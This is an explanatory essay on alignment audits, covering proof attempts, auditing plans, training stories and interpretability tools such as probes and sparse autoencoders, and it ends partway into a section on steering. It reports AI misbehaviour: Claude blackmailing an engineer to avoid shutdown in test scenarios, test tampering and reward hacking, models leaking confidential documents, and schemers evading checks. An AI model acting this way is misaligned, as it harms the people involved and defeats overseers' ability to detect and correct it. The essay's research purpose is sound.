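# Checking whether a training method has produced an aligned AI when alignment cannot be proven

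## Why developers check a trained model instead of proving it aligned

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, approach this problem mainly through training. They choose data and rewards that they expect to produce good behaviour, and the resulting model usually behaves well, but they have no proof that it is aligned. Before relying on the model, they can test how it behaves and study the computation inside it, a field called interpretability. Researchers call an organised investigation of this sort an alignment audit. Whether the model passes or fails, the developer has to judge how far the result should change their confidence in the model.

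### What training leaves open

A language model is a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations governed by numbers called weights. A commercial model has billions of weights, and nobody chooses them by hand. In pretraining, software has the network predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text. After every batch of predictions, the software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet act as an assistant.

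In finetuning, developers train the base model towards helpful and honest behaviour. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, or another model compares them using written principles, a method Anthropic calls Constitutional AI. For some tasks, a program can score the answers, for example by running code the model wrote. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the better-rated ones more likely.

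All of these scores are based on the model's output, not directly on why the model produced it, so quite different models can come through the same training with the same score. An *aligned* model pursues what its developers intend, including in situations that the training did not cover. A *misaligned* model has aims or dispositions that conflict with that intention, whether or not it hides them. A *scheming* model is a misaligned model that behaves well in training and tests to keep its aims and act on them later.

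Suppose a developer wants working software and rewards code that passes a set of tests. An aligned model writes code that works. A model that has learned to aim only at passing the tests writes the same code while honest work is the easiest way to pass, but starts tampering with the tests once that becomes easier. A scheming model with some unrelated aim also writes working code, because it predicts that the developer would respond to bad code by retraining it and removing that aim. On the training tasks, all three models produce the same output and earn the same reward, so training does not favor one over another.

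Further behavioural tests, which examine only what a model says and does, can catch the model that aims to pass tests if someone thinks of the right situation. Even in the right situation, they may miss the scheming model if it recognises that it is being tested.

### Why nobody can supply a proof

Engineers do prove things about software. For example, Jason Gross, who has worked on proofs about neural networks, was earlier on the team that verified the encryption code for HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic (Daniel Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*). A proof needs a precise statement to prove and a feasible way to derive it from the system, and both are hard to obtain for alignment.

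The difficulty with the statement shows up in the form of theorem that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out to prove:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\,[\,f(l, M(t))\,] \ge b$$

Here $M$ is the model, $D$ is a probability distribution over inputs $t$ paired with correct answers $l$, and $f$ is a rule that scores the model's output. The theorem guarantees that the average score is at least $b$. $f$ can be any scoring rule that someone can specify formally. Specifying it takes one line for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has an $f$ for "pursues what its developers intend". Nobody has the right $D$ either, because the definition of alignment covers situations that no one has listed.

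The Alignment Research Center (ARC), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also acknowledges that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, though people have been trying to find one for a very long time. A developer could instead prove that a model satisfies a rough formalisation, but somebody would still have to judge informally whether the formula matches the intention, and that judgement could be wrong. Narrower properties, such as a program never writing outside a certain folder, are easier to state. Proofs of them would be worth having, but would not show that the model is aligned.

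The other difficulty is that proofs about neural networks have so far covered only very small ones. Gross and colleagues worked with a transformer, the network design that language models use, with just one layer and one attention head (the component that determines which parts of the input to draw on). Its weight matrices contain about 8,300 weights in total. The network takes four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. The team trained 151 versions from different random starting points, and on average these gave the right answer on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

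The crudest way to prove that figure is to run the model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. This takes about a minute and gives the exact accuracy. It quickly becomes infeasible for longer inputs, because each additional number multiplies the work by at least 64. Gross told Filan that a version with twenty numbers would need something like the training time of GPT-4. If anything, that estimate is too low, because there would be 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶, inputs to run.

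A shorter proof has to exploit some understanding of how the model works, which interpretability can provide. Gross and colleagues took the network apart and found that the attention head gives exponentially more weight to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They also showed that a network of this design must be right on an input if it is right on all the simpler sequences that keep the input's largest number and last number and use at most one other value from it. The proof then has to cover on the order of 64³ cases instead of 64⁴, and with some further shortcuts it needs about four million times less arithmetic than the brute-force version. It guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%, averaged over the 151 models.

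Shortening the proof therefore lowered the guarantee by about four and a half percentage points. Even shorter proofs, which replace parts of the network with simplified versions, guaranteed only about 70% at best, and some variants guaranteed less than a thousandth of one percent.

The decline occurs because a prover has to assume the worst about every part of the network that the proof does not explain. Real networks are full of small leftover terms that look like noise and roughly cancel out in practice. Unless the prover understands why they cancel, the proof has to allow for the most harmful combination of them. This allowance grows with each component, which is a problem for scaling the method up. In one of the team's attempts, it was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, even in a single-layer network. The team suspects that in many cases no short explanation exists for why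 such errors don't build up.

Proofs about large models may still be possible. Gross told Filan that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle, and he was advising projects that retrain networks to suppress the noise. He also said the work began as a way to get proofs and became a way to grade interpretations by how short a proof and how tight a bound they yield. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a method for assessing explanations that researchers have obtained by other means.

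A guarantee about average accuracy is also not enough for safety, because a model that does something disastrous once in a hundred thousand cases can still score 99.99%. Filan raised a version of this problem with Gross, who answered that the same proof strategy can give rare inputs as much weight as one likes. The bounds might then get much worse.

ARC, which funded the compact-proofs project, now hopes to replace proof with something weaker. It wants to estimate from a model's weights how often the model would fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to appear in a sample. The main rule for such a "mechanistic" estimate is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

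For example, suppose someone wants to know whether more of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. A sampling method checks a thousand of them and extrapolates the balance to the rest. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that even and odd counts are equally common and that each number's result is independent of the others, so checking a thousand numbers changes the estimate only by their tiny share of the total. Because the presumption could be false, the estimate is not a proof. ARC is betting that whenever such a presumption fails, there is a structural reason that researchers can find and supply to the estimator.

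ARC's full plan is to watch a model during training, identify structure as it forms in the weights, use that structure to improve the estimator, and train the model until the estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. So far, ARC has only a method for a simple type of network with random inputs, which estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does when averaged over many settings of the weights. The overview, which does not claim to speak for all of ARC, concedes that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem about structure in trained networks. ARC has also spent very little time lately on what the model should be aligned to, so its work does not supply the missing definition of alignment.

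ARC wants to monitor training itself because inspecting the finished model might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a model's weights could end up in such a state, studying them would reveal nothing beyond the model's behavior. A developer who inspects only the final model assumes that ordinary training does not hide things that well. This is an empirical assumption, though it seems reasonable for now.

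### Inspecting the model and trying again

The plan of checking the model and going back if something is wrong has a fairly clear early statement. In 2019 Chris Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, wrote up Olah's thinking after long conversations with him. Olah, commenting under Hubinger's post, called it "a pretty accurate description" of his views. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

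Olah ranked auditing first among the ways interpretability might make such systems safer, because it gives the developer a second chance. Before deployment, the developer uses every available tool to see what the model has learned. If it has learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, the developer discards it and trains another. Olah preferred to audit continuously as models grew more capable, rather than only just before release. He also wanted tools that catch problems reliably, and his team was measuring its progress with an auditing game in which one researcher plants a flaw in a network and another has to find it.

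Hubinger wrote that the mulligan helps as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. This is a large exception, but narrower than it may look. A scheming model hides its aims in its outputs, but to defeat an internal inspection it would also have to hide them in its own computation, which is a different and perhaps much harder task. Much of the hope for interpretability depends on this difference in difficulty. Its size has to be measured for a given model and tool, and the 2019 post includes no such measurements.

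Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because more capable networks would form crisper concepts. After that, he expected them to become harder to interpret again as their concepts became alien. His evidence came from image classifiers, where the stronger network InceptionV1 was more interpretable than the older AlexNet. Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, thought auditing was a good reason to work on interpretability but did not find this evidence strong. He wrote that the classifiers' concepts looked close to human ones, but that it is hard to reason about them confidently without knowing how a network builds them.

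A forum exchange in the *AI Alignment Open Thread October 2019* (2019) made the contrast between proof and checking explicit. One participant complained of a wave of optimism about interpretability that looked to him like a failure to think things through. Rohin Shah partly agreed. He said that people who want a proof that an AGI is safe, or who expect AI capability to jump suddenly, are unlikely to get what they want from interpretability. But he argued that people who expect gradual progress should want ordinary engineering practice, which obviously includes inspecting the system.

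Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave an answer that fits his wider optimism about AI. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) reports that he put the chance of AI systems being safe without additional intervention at 90%, largely because he expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to correct safety problems as they came up.

In the open thread, Shah claimed that engineering practices would probably work here because they usually do. He added that this depends on a first failure not being fatal, since such practices deliver "high degrees of reliability, not perfect reliability". The sceptic pointed to social media algorithms, which stay in use although many people think them harmful, partly because companies compete. Shah called that mainly a problem of social coordination, since engineering lets people notice a problem before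 it becomes a catastrophe but somebody still has to act on it. The sceptic then conceded that he was more hopeful about interpretability as a way of *noticing* that a model is misaligned, and said he had been objecting to people who expected it to *solve* alignment.

Another participant responded to the worry that inspection will sometimes be wrong by comparing it to bridge building. Engineers can safely use simplified physics that is slightly off, he argued, because a bridge does not seek out the cases where the physics fails, and by default a neural network would not exploit the gaps in an inspection either. He later revised this, saying that in some circumstances a model can be expected to work against its inspectors, and that naive use of inspection tools can then fail. The revision seems right, and it brings back Hubinger's exception. Engineering experience is good evidence about checks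 on things that do not respond to being checked, but much weaker evidence about checks on a scheming model.

### Putting up Bumpers

The fullest current version of the plan is Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay from April of that year. The title refers to the rails that bowling alleys raise along the gutters so that a beginner's badly aimed ball still reaches the pins. Developers may not know how to aim well, on this view, but they can build enough ways of catching a bad result and correcting it. There are seven steps:

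1. Start with a pretrained base model.
2. Finetune it into a helpful, harmless and honest agent with present-day methods.
3. At several points along the way, run alignment audits that use many techniques in parallel, among them interpretability and prompts that take the model out of its usual role as an assistant.
4. If there are signs of misalignment, find the approximate cause quickly.
5. Rewind the finetuning as far as necessary and make another attempt, using what the diagnosis taught.
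6. Repeat until the model appears, as best anyone can tell, to be well aligned. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, change plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable.
7. Roll the model out, inside the company and to customers, and keep monitoring it. Serious warning signs at this stage lead back to step 4.

Since Olah proposed his mulligan, interpretability has become one of about half a dozen kinds of check, and developers now diagnose a failure before they try again. Anthropic reports a small example. Evaluations of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found reward hacking on coding tasks, meaning that the model earned reward by tricks instead of doing the task, and changes to the finetuning partly fixed it.

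The essay's plan depends on two expectations: that the loop will end after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that a model that passes the final check is very likely to be aligned. The author acknowledges that the second is uncertain.

Checking a trained model instead of proving it aligned relies on several assumptions. The first is that if an early AGI system is misaligned enough to do unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. The second is that alignment is hard enough for checks to be useful but achievable with roughly today's methods, since otherwise developers would keep retraining and checking without ever producing an aligned model. The third is that theory will advance too slowly to replace checking. If researchers could soon predict reliably whether a given training run will produce an aligned model, it would make more sense to invest in the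 theory.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about detection, and the evidence for that premise is thin. Anthropic cites a first large audit, under relatively favourable conditions, in which several independent methods found facts about a model that ordinary behavioural testing did not readily show. It adds that, as of April 2025, it had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing of this kind clearly could not have caught. This observation is weaker evidence than it appears, because Anthropic would not have counted a case that every method missed.

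The plan covers only "early AGI", meaning systems that match human experts in at least some important fields and can take over much of AI research, but are not substantially superhuman. According to the essay, evading every check would be extremely hard for a model in this range. A scheming model would have to act on its intention without leaving any trace in its readable internal features or its written reasoning, while testers manipulate its inputs and internal states at will. It would also have to tell real opportunities from staged ones, and do all this without much room for silent reasoning, since present designs do much of their longer thinking in text.

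Above that range, Anthropic expects the main assumptions to start failing. A system far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might evade the checks in ways no human tester would think of, and existing training methods might no longer produce aligned models. Anthropic hopes that early AGI systems will by then be doing much of the safety research, which makes it especially important that those systems are aligned.

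The essay acknowledges that its approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. It compares the resulting depth of understanding to that of today's machine-learning engineering rather than aerospace engineering. Each return to step 5 also selects slightly for models that get past the checks, which limits how many times a developer can safely repeat the process. The reasoning also depends on the checks having different blind spots, because six methods that all miss the same kind of scheming model offer little more protection than one.

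### Three numbers that describe a check

How confident developers can be that a model is aligned after it passes a check depends on three quantities. The *prior* is the estimated probability, before the check, that the model is aligned. The *hit rate* is the share of misaligned models that the check flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of aligned models that it flags.

Suppose a training method produces 90 aligned models and 10 misaligned ones in every hundred, so the prior probability that any one model is aligned is 90%. A check flags 8 of the 10 misaligned models, a hit rate of 80%, and 9 of the 90 aligned ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Of the 83 models that pass, 81 are aligned, so passing raises the probability that a model is aligned from 90% to about 98%. Of the 17 that fail, 9 are aligned. A model that fails in this example is about as likely to be aligned as misaligned, which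 is a good reason to look for the cause of the failure before discarding the model.

The figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Researchers have to measure a hit rate on models they already know are misaligned, and it may be high for models that only aim to pass tests but low for scheming ones. The prior is even harder to estimate, because nobody can train a hundred frontier models and count how many are aligned. Developers have to base it on their reasons for expecting this training method to produce an aligned model. Some researchers write out this argument in full as a "training story".

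## Stating why the training method should work

Suppose an inspector finds a pattern of activity inside a model that appears whenever someone is testing it. Whether this counts against the model depends on what its developer expected, because an aligned model may also recognise a test and behave as it would anywhere else. If the developer wrote down in advance that recognising a test should not change the model's choices, the inspector can suppress the pattern and see whether the choices change. Without such a statement, people can explain almost any finding as harmless or alarming after they have seen it.

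Evan Hubinger proposed a format for these statements, the *training story*, in *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* A training story sets out how a developer thinks training will go and what sort of model it will produce. It consists of a *training goal*, which describes the desired model, and a *training rationale*, which explains why the developer expects training to produce that model.

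### What goes into a training story

Hubinger's introductory example is a network that recognises cats in photographs. The training goal describes the network's intended inner workings, in which it recognises cats by roughly the visual cues that people use. The goal must also include a reason why such a network would be safe. Detecting fur and ears involves no planning, so a network that did only this would have no aims to act on.

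The training rationale starts with the constraints on the trained network. It must label the training photographs correctly, and it must be a network that the chosen architecture can implement. Many networks satisfy both constraints. In principle, they include one that has its own goal of classifying cats and would pursue that goal by other means if it could. The rationale therefore also needs what Hubinger calls nudges, which are reasons why training would favour the intended network over the others. For example, using human-like cues may be the simplest solution.

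This story was partly false, since there is now evidence that image classifiers use cues quite unlike the ones humans use. It was still useful because it was specific enough for evidence to contradict it.

For a powerful AI, Hubinger asks whether every model that fits the training goal would be good for the world, and whether the training would produce one. He also asks whether the method is feasible and whether the resulting AI could compete with AIs built less carefully. The first test is demanding because a single bad model that fits the goal is enough to fail it. "The model is helpful" is a poor training goal, since a scheming model can be helpful for years. A goal that describes the model's internal workings excludes more bad models and gives an inspector more to check.

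A training story is narrower than a *safety case*, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A training story has to concern the kind of model that training produces, whereas a safety case can succeed by showing that a system is too weak to do serious harm, whatever it aims at.

### A story for a language model, and three rivals

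A company that finetunes a language model using written principles and ratings from people and other models might want the model to base its actions on its understanding of what developers and users want, with the principles as a guide. The model should do this equally in a short chat, in a long task with software tools, and when nobody is watching. Such a model would have no motive to deceive people or resist correction.

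Training requires the model's outputs to score well. Developers commonly train a separate reward model to predict human preferences, as *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes, so the score is only a prediction of what people want.

A network that has learned to predict human writing in pretraining already has some grasp of what honest and considerate people do, so finetuning may only need to bring out that character. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) draws on a version of this idea called the persona selection model, according to which pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

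At least three other kinds of model satisfy the same constraint. One has learned a *proxy*, something that accompanied good behaviour in training but isn't the same thing, like the coding model that aims only to pass tests. That model's choices would depend mainly on internal features that track the tests, and very little on features that track the user's needs. It would behave badly whenever passing the tests didn't meet those needs, and it would do so whether or not it was observed, because it isn't hiding anything.

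A *reward-seeking* model can write the same code because it predicts how its output will be scored and does whatever scores best. An inspector would expect to find a representation of the grader inside the model, and would expect changes to that representation to alter the model's choices even on tasks where honest work scores best. To tell whether a model is a reward seeker or has the proxy, a developer could convince it that the tests will not affect its score this time. A model with the proxy would keep tampering with the tests, while a reward seeker would stop.

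A scheming model would also track how people evaluate it, but as a means to another end. It would need a lasting aim that its developers did not intend, a way to tell tests from real opportunities, and the reasoning to see that behaving well now would help it keep that aim. It would behave differently from the intended model only once it concluded that it could act on its aim and get away with it.

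Any capable model, including an aligned one, will know what a grader is, what users want and what a test looks like, so an inspector learns little by finding that knowledge. The four hypotheses differ over which parts of that knowledge determine the model's choices. To find out, an inspector has to establish cause and effect, for example by changing something inside the model and watching what it does. A real model could also be a mixture, acting on the intended character in some situations and on a proxy in others.

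*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows in a small experiment that good behaviour on the training data does not determine a model's underlying values. The researchers trained two copies of a base model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents about different sets of principles. The first copy's documents attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's attributed them to a liking for American culture. Both copies were then finetuned on the same conversations expressing those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. Nobody could have learned the models' values from the finetuning data alone, although the experiment does not show how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the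 researchers created the difference on purpose.

### Checking an argument instead of explaining a network

Arguing in advance that the training method should work can also make interpretability more manageable. Nobody can yet explain a large network completely, partly because it contains so many weak connections that each slightly affect the result. Researchers can show that a given neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves, and roughly how, but it is harder to show that the other neurons don't. If a developer already has good reasons to expect an aligned model, the inspector can focus on where those reasons might fail.

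This saves the most work when the claim to check is that something is present. If a model is supposed to consult its developers' intentions, an inspector can look for the computation that does it. But an argument that rules out scheming also depends on no part of the network serving a hidden aim. Checking that takes almost as much work as explaining the whole network. The developer may have reasons to think that a hidden aim would need a lot of machinery, or machinery of a recognisable kind, but somebody has to check those reasons too.

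It is worse if the argument leaves out the way the model actually goes wrong, because a misaligned model can then pass every planned check. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated a gap of this sort that Anthropic ran into with its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios where it worked as an agent inside a company, Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour had consisted of chat without software tools, which had been enough while people used the models mainly for chat. The unstated premise was that good behaviour in conversation would carry over to work with tools. An inspector who examined only how Claude handled harmful requests in chat could easily have missed the failure.

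Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
- The behaviour had spread from other parts of training, such as training for capability.
- The safety training had left a gap, and in that gap the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

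They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. In one scenario the model misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it had partly left its trained character. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This is only suggestive, because good examples might have helped under any of the three explanations. Better evidence is that alignment improved during the later reinforcement learning, even in a run without the new data. If reinforcement learning had been causing the blackmail, more of it should have made the blackmail worse.

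Writing the training story down might have exposed the gap earlier, because someone reading a line such as "behaviour in chat carries over to tool use" might have thought to test it. But nobody can write down every premise, so developers need some open-ended searching alongside the targeted checks, and they should assign some probability to failures they haven't listed.

### Why informed people start from different priors

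The prior depends on how convincing the training rationale is, how earlier models from similar training turned out, and whether good behaviour will continue in situations unlike any in training. Informed people disagree sharply about the last of these. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* is a long debate about it from November 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is known for his pessimism about AI.

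Shah imagined an AI that drafts replies to tweets, emails and messages, and learns from people's judgements of the drafts. Yudkowsky called such situations "weak-safe", meaning that the AI is too weak in them to do damage or to fool the people who rate it. But an AI that could do something large enough to save the world would face situations that differ from these in ways no training example had covered, and its own thinking would have changed as well.

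Yudkowsky expected the AI's ability to carry over, pointing out that humans generalise from the savannah to the vacuum, but he expected its *corrigibility*, its willingness to accept correction, to fail. Shah saw "no particular reason for it to be safe", but no great reason for it to be unsafe either. He would not be hugely shocked if what people want is natural enough for a system to pick it up from the weak-safe situations alone.

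Part of Yudkowsky's case was that MIRI and visitors to its workshops had looked for, but not found, a sensible mathematical description of a goal-directed agent that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to make them do it. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, added that training constantly rewards the patterns of thought that bring success in many domains, whereas the specific values people care about are not latent in the tasks. Shah replied that a lot of human values are latent in internet text, which language models learn to predict, and that training on human feedback is not very far from those values.

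Shah's reply plausibly explains how a model comes to *know* what people value, but a scheming model would know it too. Shah acknowledged elsewhere in the conversation that even perfect training on the right objective would not establish that the system wants that objective, since it might want something that merely matched it in the training situations. Soares made a related point about correction. A weak AI's acceptance of correction looks the same whether the AI is corrigible, is pursuing good ends on its own judgement, or has other aims and calculates that resisting would risk a shutdown.

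Shah was most puzzled by the pessimists' confidence. He usually agreed that a *guarantee* of safety would require solving each problem they raised, but he did not agree that an unsolved problem made disaster nearly certain. Yudkowsky compared AI to rockets, which tend to explode because the forces in them are large relative to the strength of the materials. He argued that surprises under such forces are mostly unpleasant, and that a good forecaster should allow for this from the start.

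Shah suggested that his disagreement with Yudkowsky might be about whether people can learn anything about a system too powerful to control by working with systems they can control. He thought people mostly can. Yudkowsky answered that people do learn something from early failures, but they learn that the problem is harder than they hoped, not how to solve it. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky will keep a low prior that a very powerful system is aligned, even if present models behave well, and will need much stronger evidence from a check before relying on such a system.

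### The situation that nobody can safely test

No one can safely run the experiment that could settle the disagreement, because of a problem that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Once safety depends on a model's motives, people are giving it options that could lead to catastrophe and relying on it to reject them. The only direct test is to offer the model such an option for real, and if it accepts, people may not get a second attempt.

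He thinks confidence is still possible. He is quite sure his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. The moon landing also worked on the first try that mattered. A model only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one.

The comparison with Bob is only partly reassuring, because people have long experience of friends and share a human nature with them. Carlsmith lists several reasons why AI is harder. Developers may be unable to judge whether behaviour is good even in a safe test, or may see that it is bad and fail to train it away. They cannot create some informative situations, such as a world in which somebody really has cured cancer. The model may be working against its testers, and its internal processes are hard to interpret. More capable models also have dangerous options in more situations,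 so fewer situations are safe to test.

Carlsmith allows that some training errors may do limited damage. For example, a model rewarded for cheating might keep cheating without wanting to take over the world. Scheming leaves much less room for error. He considers avoiding it the hardest part of the problem, because it is hard to distinguish a skilled schemer from a safe model with behavioural tests alone. Inspecting the model's internals could help by showing whether the considerations that make it behave well in safe tests would still control its choices in a dangerous situation.

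### How present training methods generalise

Recent experiments address the more modest question of whether good behaviour carries over from one safe situation to another. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about ten thousand transcripts that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always declined the unethical option. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also gave ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

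The next training set was less similar to the tests. It contained conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like material, and the model did better on a broader alignment assessment. Direct training on the test scenarios generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

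Li and colleagues found a similar transfer from chat to work with tools. They trained two open models on documents explaining a set of principles and then on simple conversations. Misbehaviour in agent scenarios fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Finetuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered it only to 48% and 14%. With enough of these conversations, though, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

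In the broadest test, Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 separately constructed evaluations and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. When the added conversations concerned only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement, so the gain came from what the developers rewarded.

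Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether the model had simply become better at recognising evaluations. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model improved on 14 of those, but the average gain there was only 3.6 points. Test recognition could have inflated the other scores, though this result doesn't prove it because the evaluations also differ in other ways. The team concedes that evaluation awareness may have contributed to the gains.

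Other results are less favourable. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, that were trained in several stages on written rules and character. No version blackmailed anyone. But the rate of lying on factual questions fell in the earlier stages, then returned almost to its original level after reinforcement learning on the constitution. In individual examples, two of the trained models sent confidential documents to an outside address when the original model had declined to.

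The choice of reward matters too. *SIGMA* (2026) reports that training on single exchanges made models safer in longer agent tasks, but that safety improved broadly only when the reward combined compliance with written principles and a more specific scoring guide. Rewarding compliance alone raised the score on a test of harmful agent behaviour from 22.6 before training to 26.7. Using the scoring guide alone lowered it to 16.1 but didn't help on tests of agentic misalignment, the kind in which Claude had resorted to blackmail.

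*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that alignment training also assumes a model will still behave well once developers connect it to tools and other supporting software. It cites a study in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agent tasks. Bad behaviour can also spread, since earlier experiments had shown that training a model to write insecure code could make it harmful and deceptive in unrelated areas. Those results were part of the reason Jagadeesh and colleagues took up their project.

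Together, these experiments make it less likely that carefully trained models have learned only a proxy tied to the form of their training conversations. A model that had learned only to behave well in chat would not have improved so much at tasks with tools. The results are weaker evidence against reward seeking, and very weak evidence against scheming, because a reward-seeking or scheming model could also do better on tests after learning what its developers want to see. All of these tests also took place in what Yudkowsky would call a weak-safe situation.

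A developer should therefore assign a separate prior to each rival hypothesis, such as that the model has learned a proxy or that it is scheming, instead of a single prior to "misaligned". If ten models in a hundred are misaligned, a check that mainly catches models that have learned proxies is far more useful when nine of the ten have learned proxies and one is scheming than when nine are scheming.

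## Choosing what to look for inside the model

An internal check helps when competing hypotheses about the model predict different results for it. A developer who suspects that a coding model aims only at passing tests therefore needs a different check from one who suspects scheming.

Nearly all the methods start from the model's activations. While a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer of the network reads that list and adds to its values. An *activation*, written $h$ below, is the list for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. At earlier layers, $h$ contains what the model has computed so far, in a format that nobody designed.

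### Linear probes

A linear probe detects a concept that the researcher has named in advance. To build one for lying, a researcher runs the model on some texts in which it lies and others in which it is honest, and records an activation from each. A simple fitting procedure then finds a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ that separate the two groups. For a new activation, the probe gives

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

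where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the model is lying. The model computes $h$ anyway, so a probe costs almost nothing to run on every answer. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called boring but effective.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) warns that probes detect correlations rather than the variables that cause a model's behaviour, and need carefully chosen data. If all the lies in the examples came from fictional villains, the probe may have learned to detect villains instead of lies. The data problem is worse for scheming, because nobody has a collection of activations from real schemers. Researchers have to use activations from models that lie under instruction or in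 role play, and hope that a schemer's lies produce similar ones.

Even a perfect probe for test recognition would not distinguish between the hypotheses, because any capable model can recognise a test. A probe for deception does better, but it could easily miss a model that pursues a proxy goal, and could miss a schemer while honest work serves its purpose.

A reader of Nanda's post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* pointed to a probe for strategic deception that seemed to be 95–99% accurate. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models, in situations unlike those the probes were trained on.

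### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder lists a model's concepts without anyone naming them first. Single neurons are a poor guide to those concepts. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when the company first examined language models, most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Networks do this because it lets them store more concepts than they have neurons, which is called *superposition*.

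The autoencoder is a second, much simpler network. It converts an activation into a far longer list $f$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ come from training, which in the standard version minimises

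$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second penalises activity in the list, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with only a few entries. Researchers call the entries *features*. To find out what a feature means, a person or another AI reads the passages that activate it most strongly and labels it.

In a reward-seeking model, an inspector might find features for graders and scores active during ordinary coding. In a scheming model, features for concealment might be active where nothing in the task calls for them. Examining which features are active can reveal an aim that nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot do.

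But the list is incomplete. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The rebuilt activation also differs from the real one, and a hidden aim could lie in the difference. A commenter on Nanda's post added that the exact strength of a feature could carry information its label leaves out. By March 2025, when Nanda talked to Josh Clymer in *White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025), enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders was waning because recent findings had cast doubt on their practical use.

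### Steering activations

Steering tests whether a representation affects what the model does. A researcher averages the activations from texts where a concept is present, subtracts the average from similar texts where it is absent, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{present}} - \bar h_{\text{absent}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

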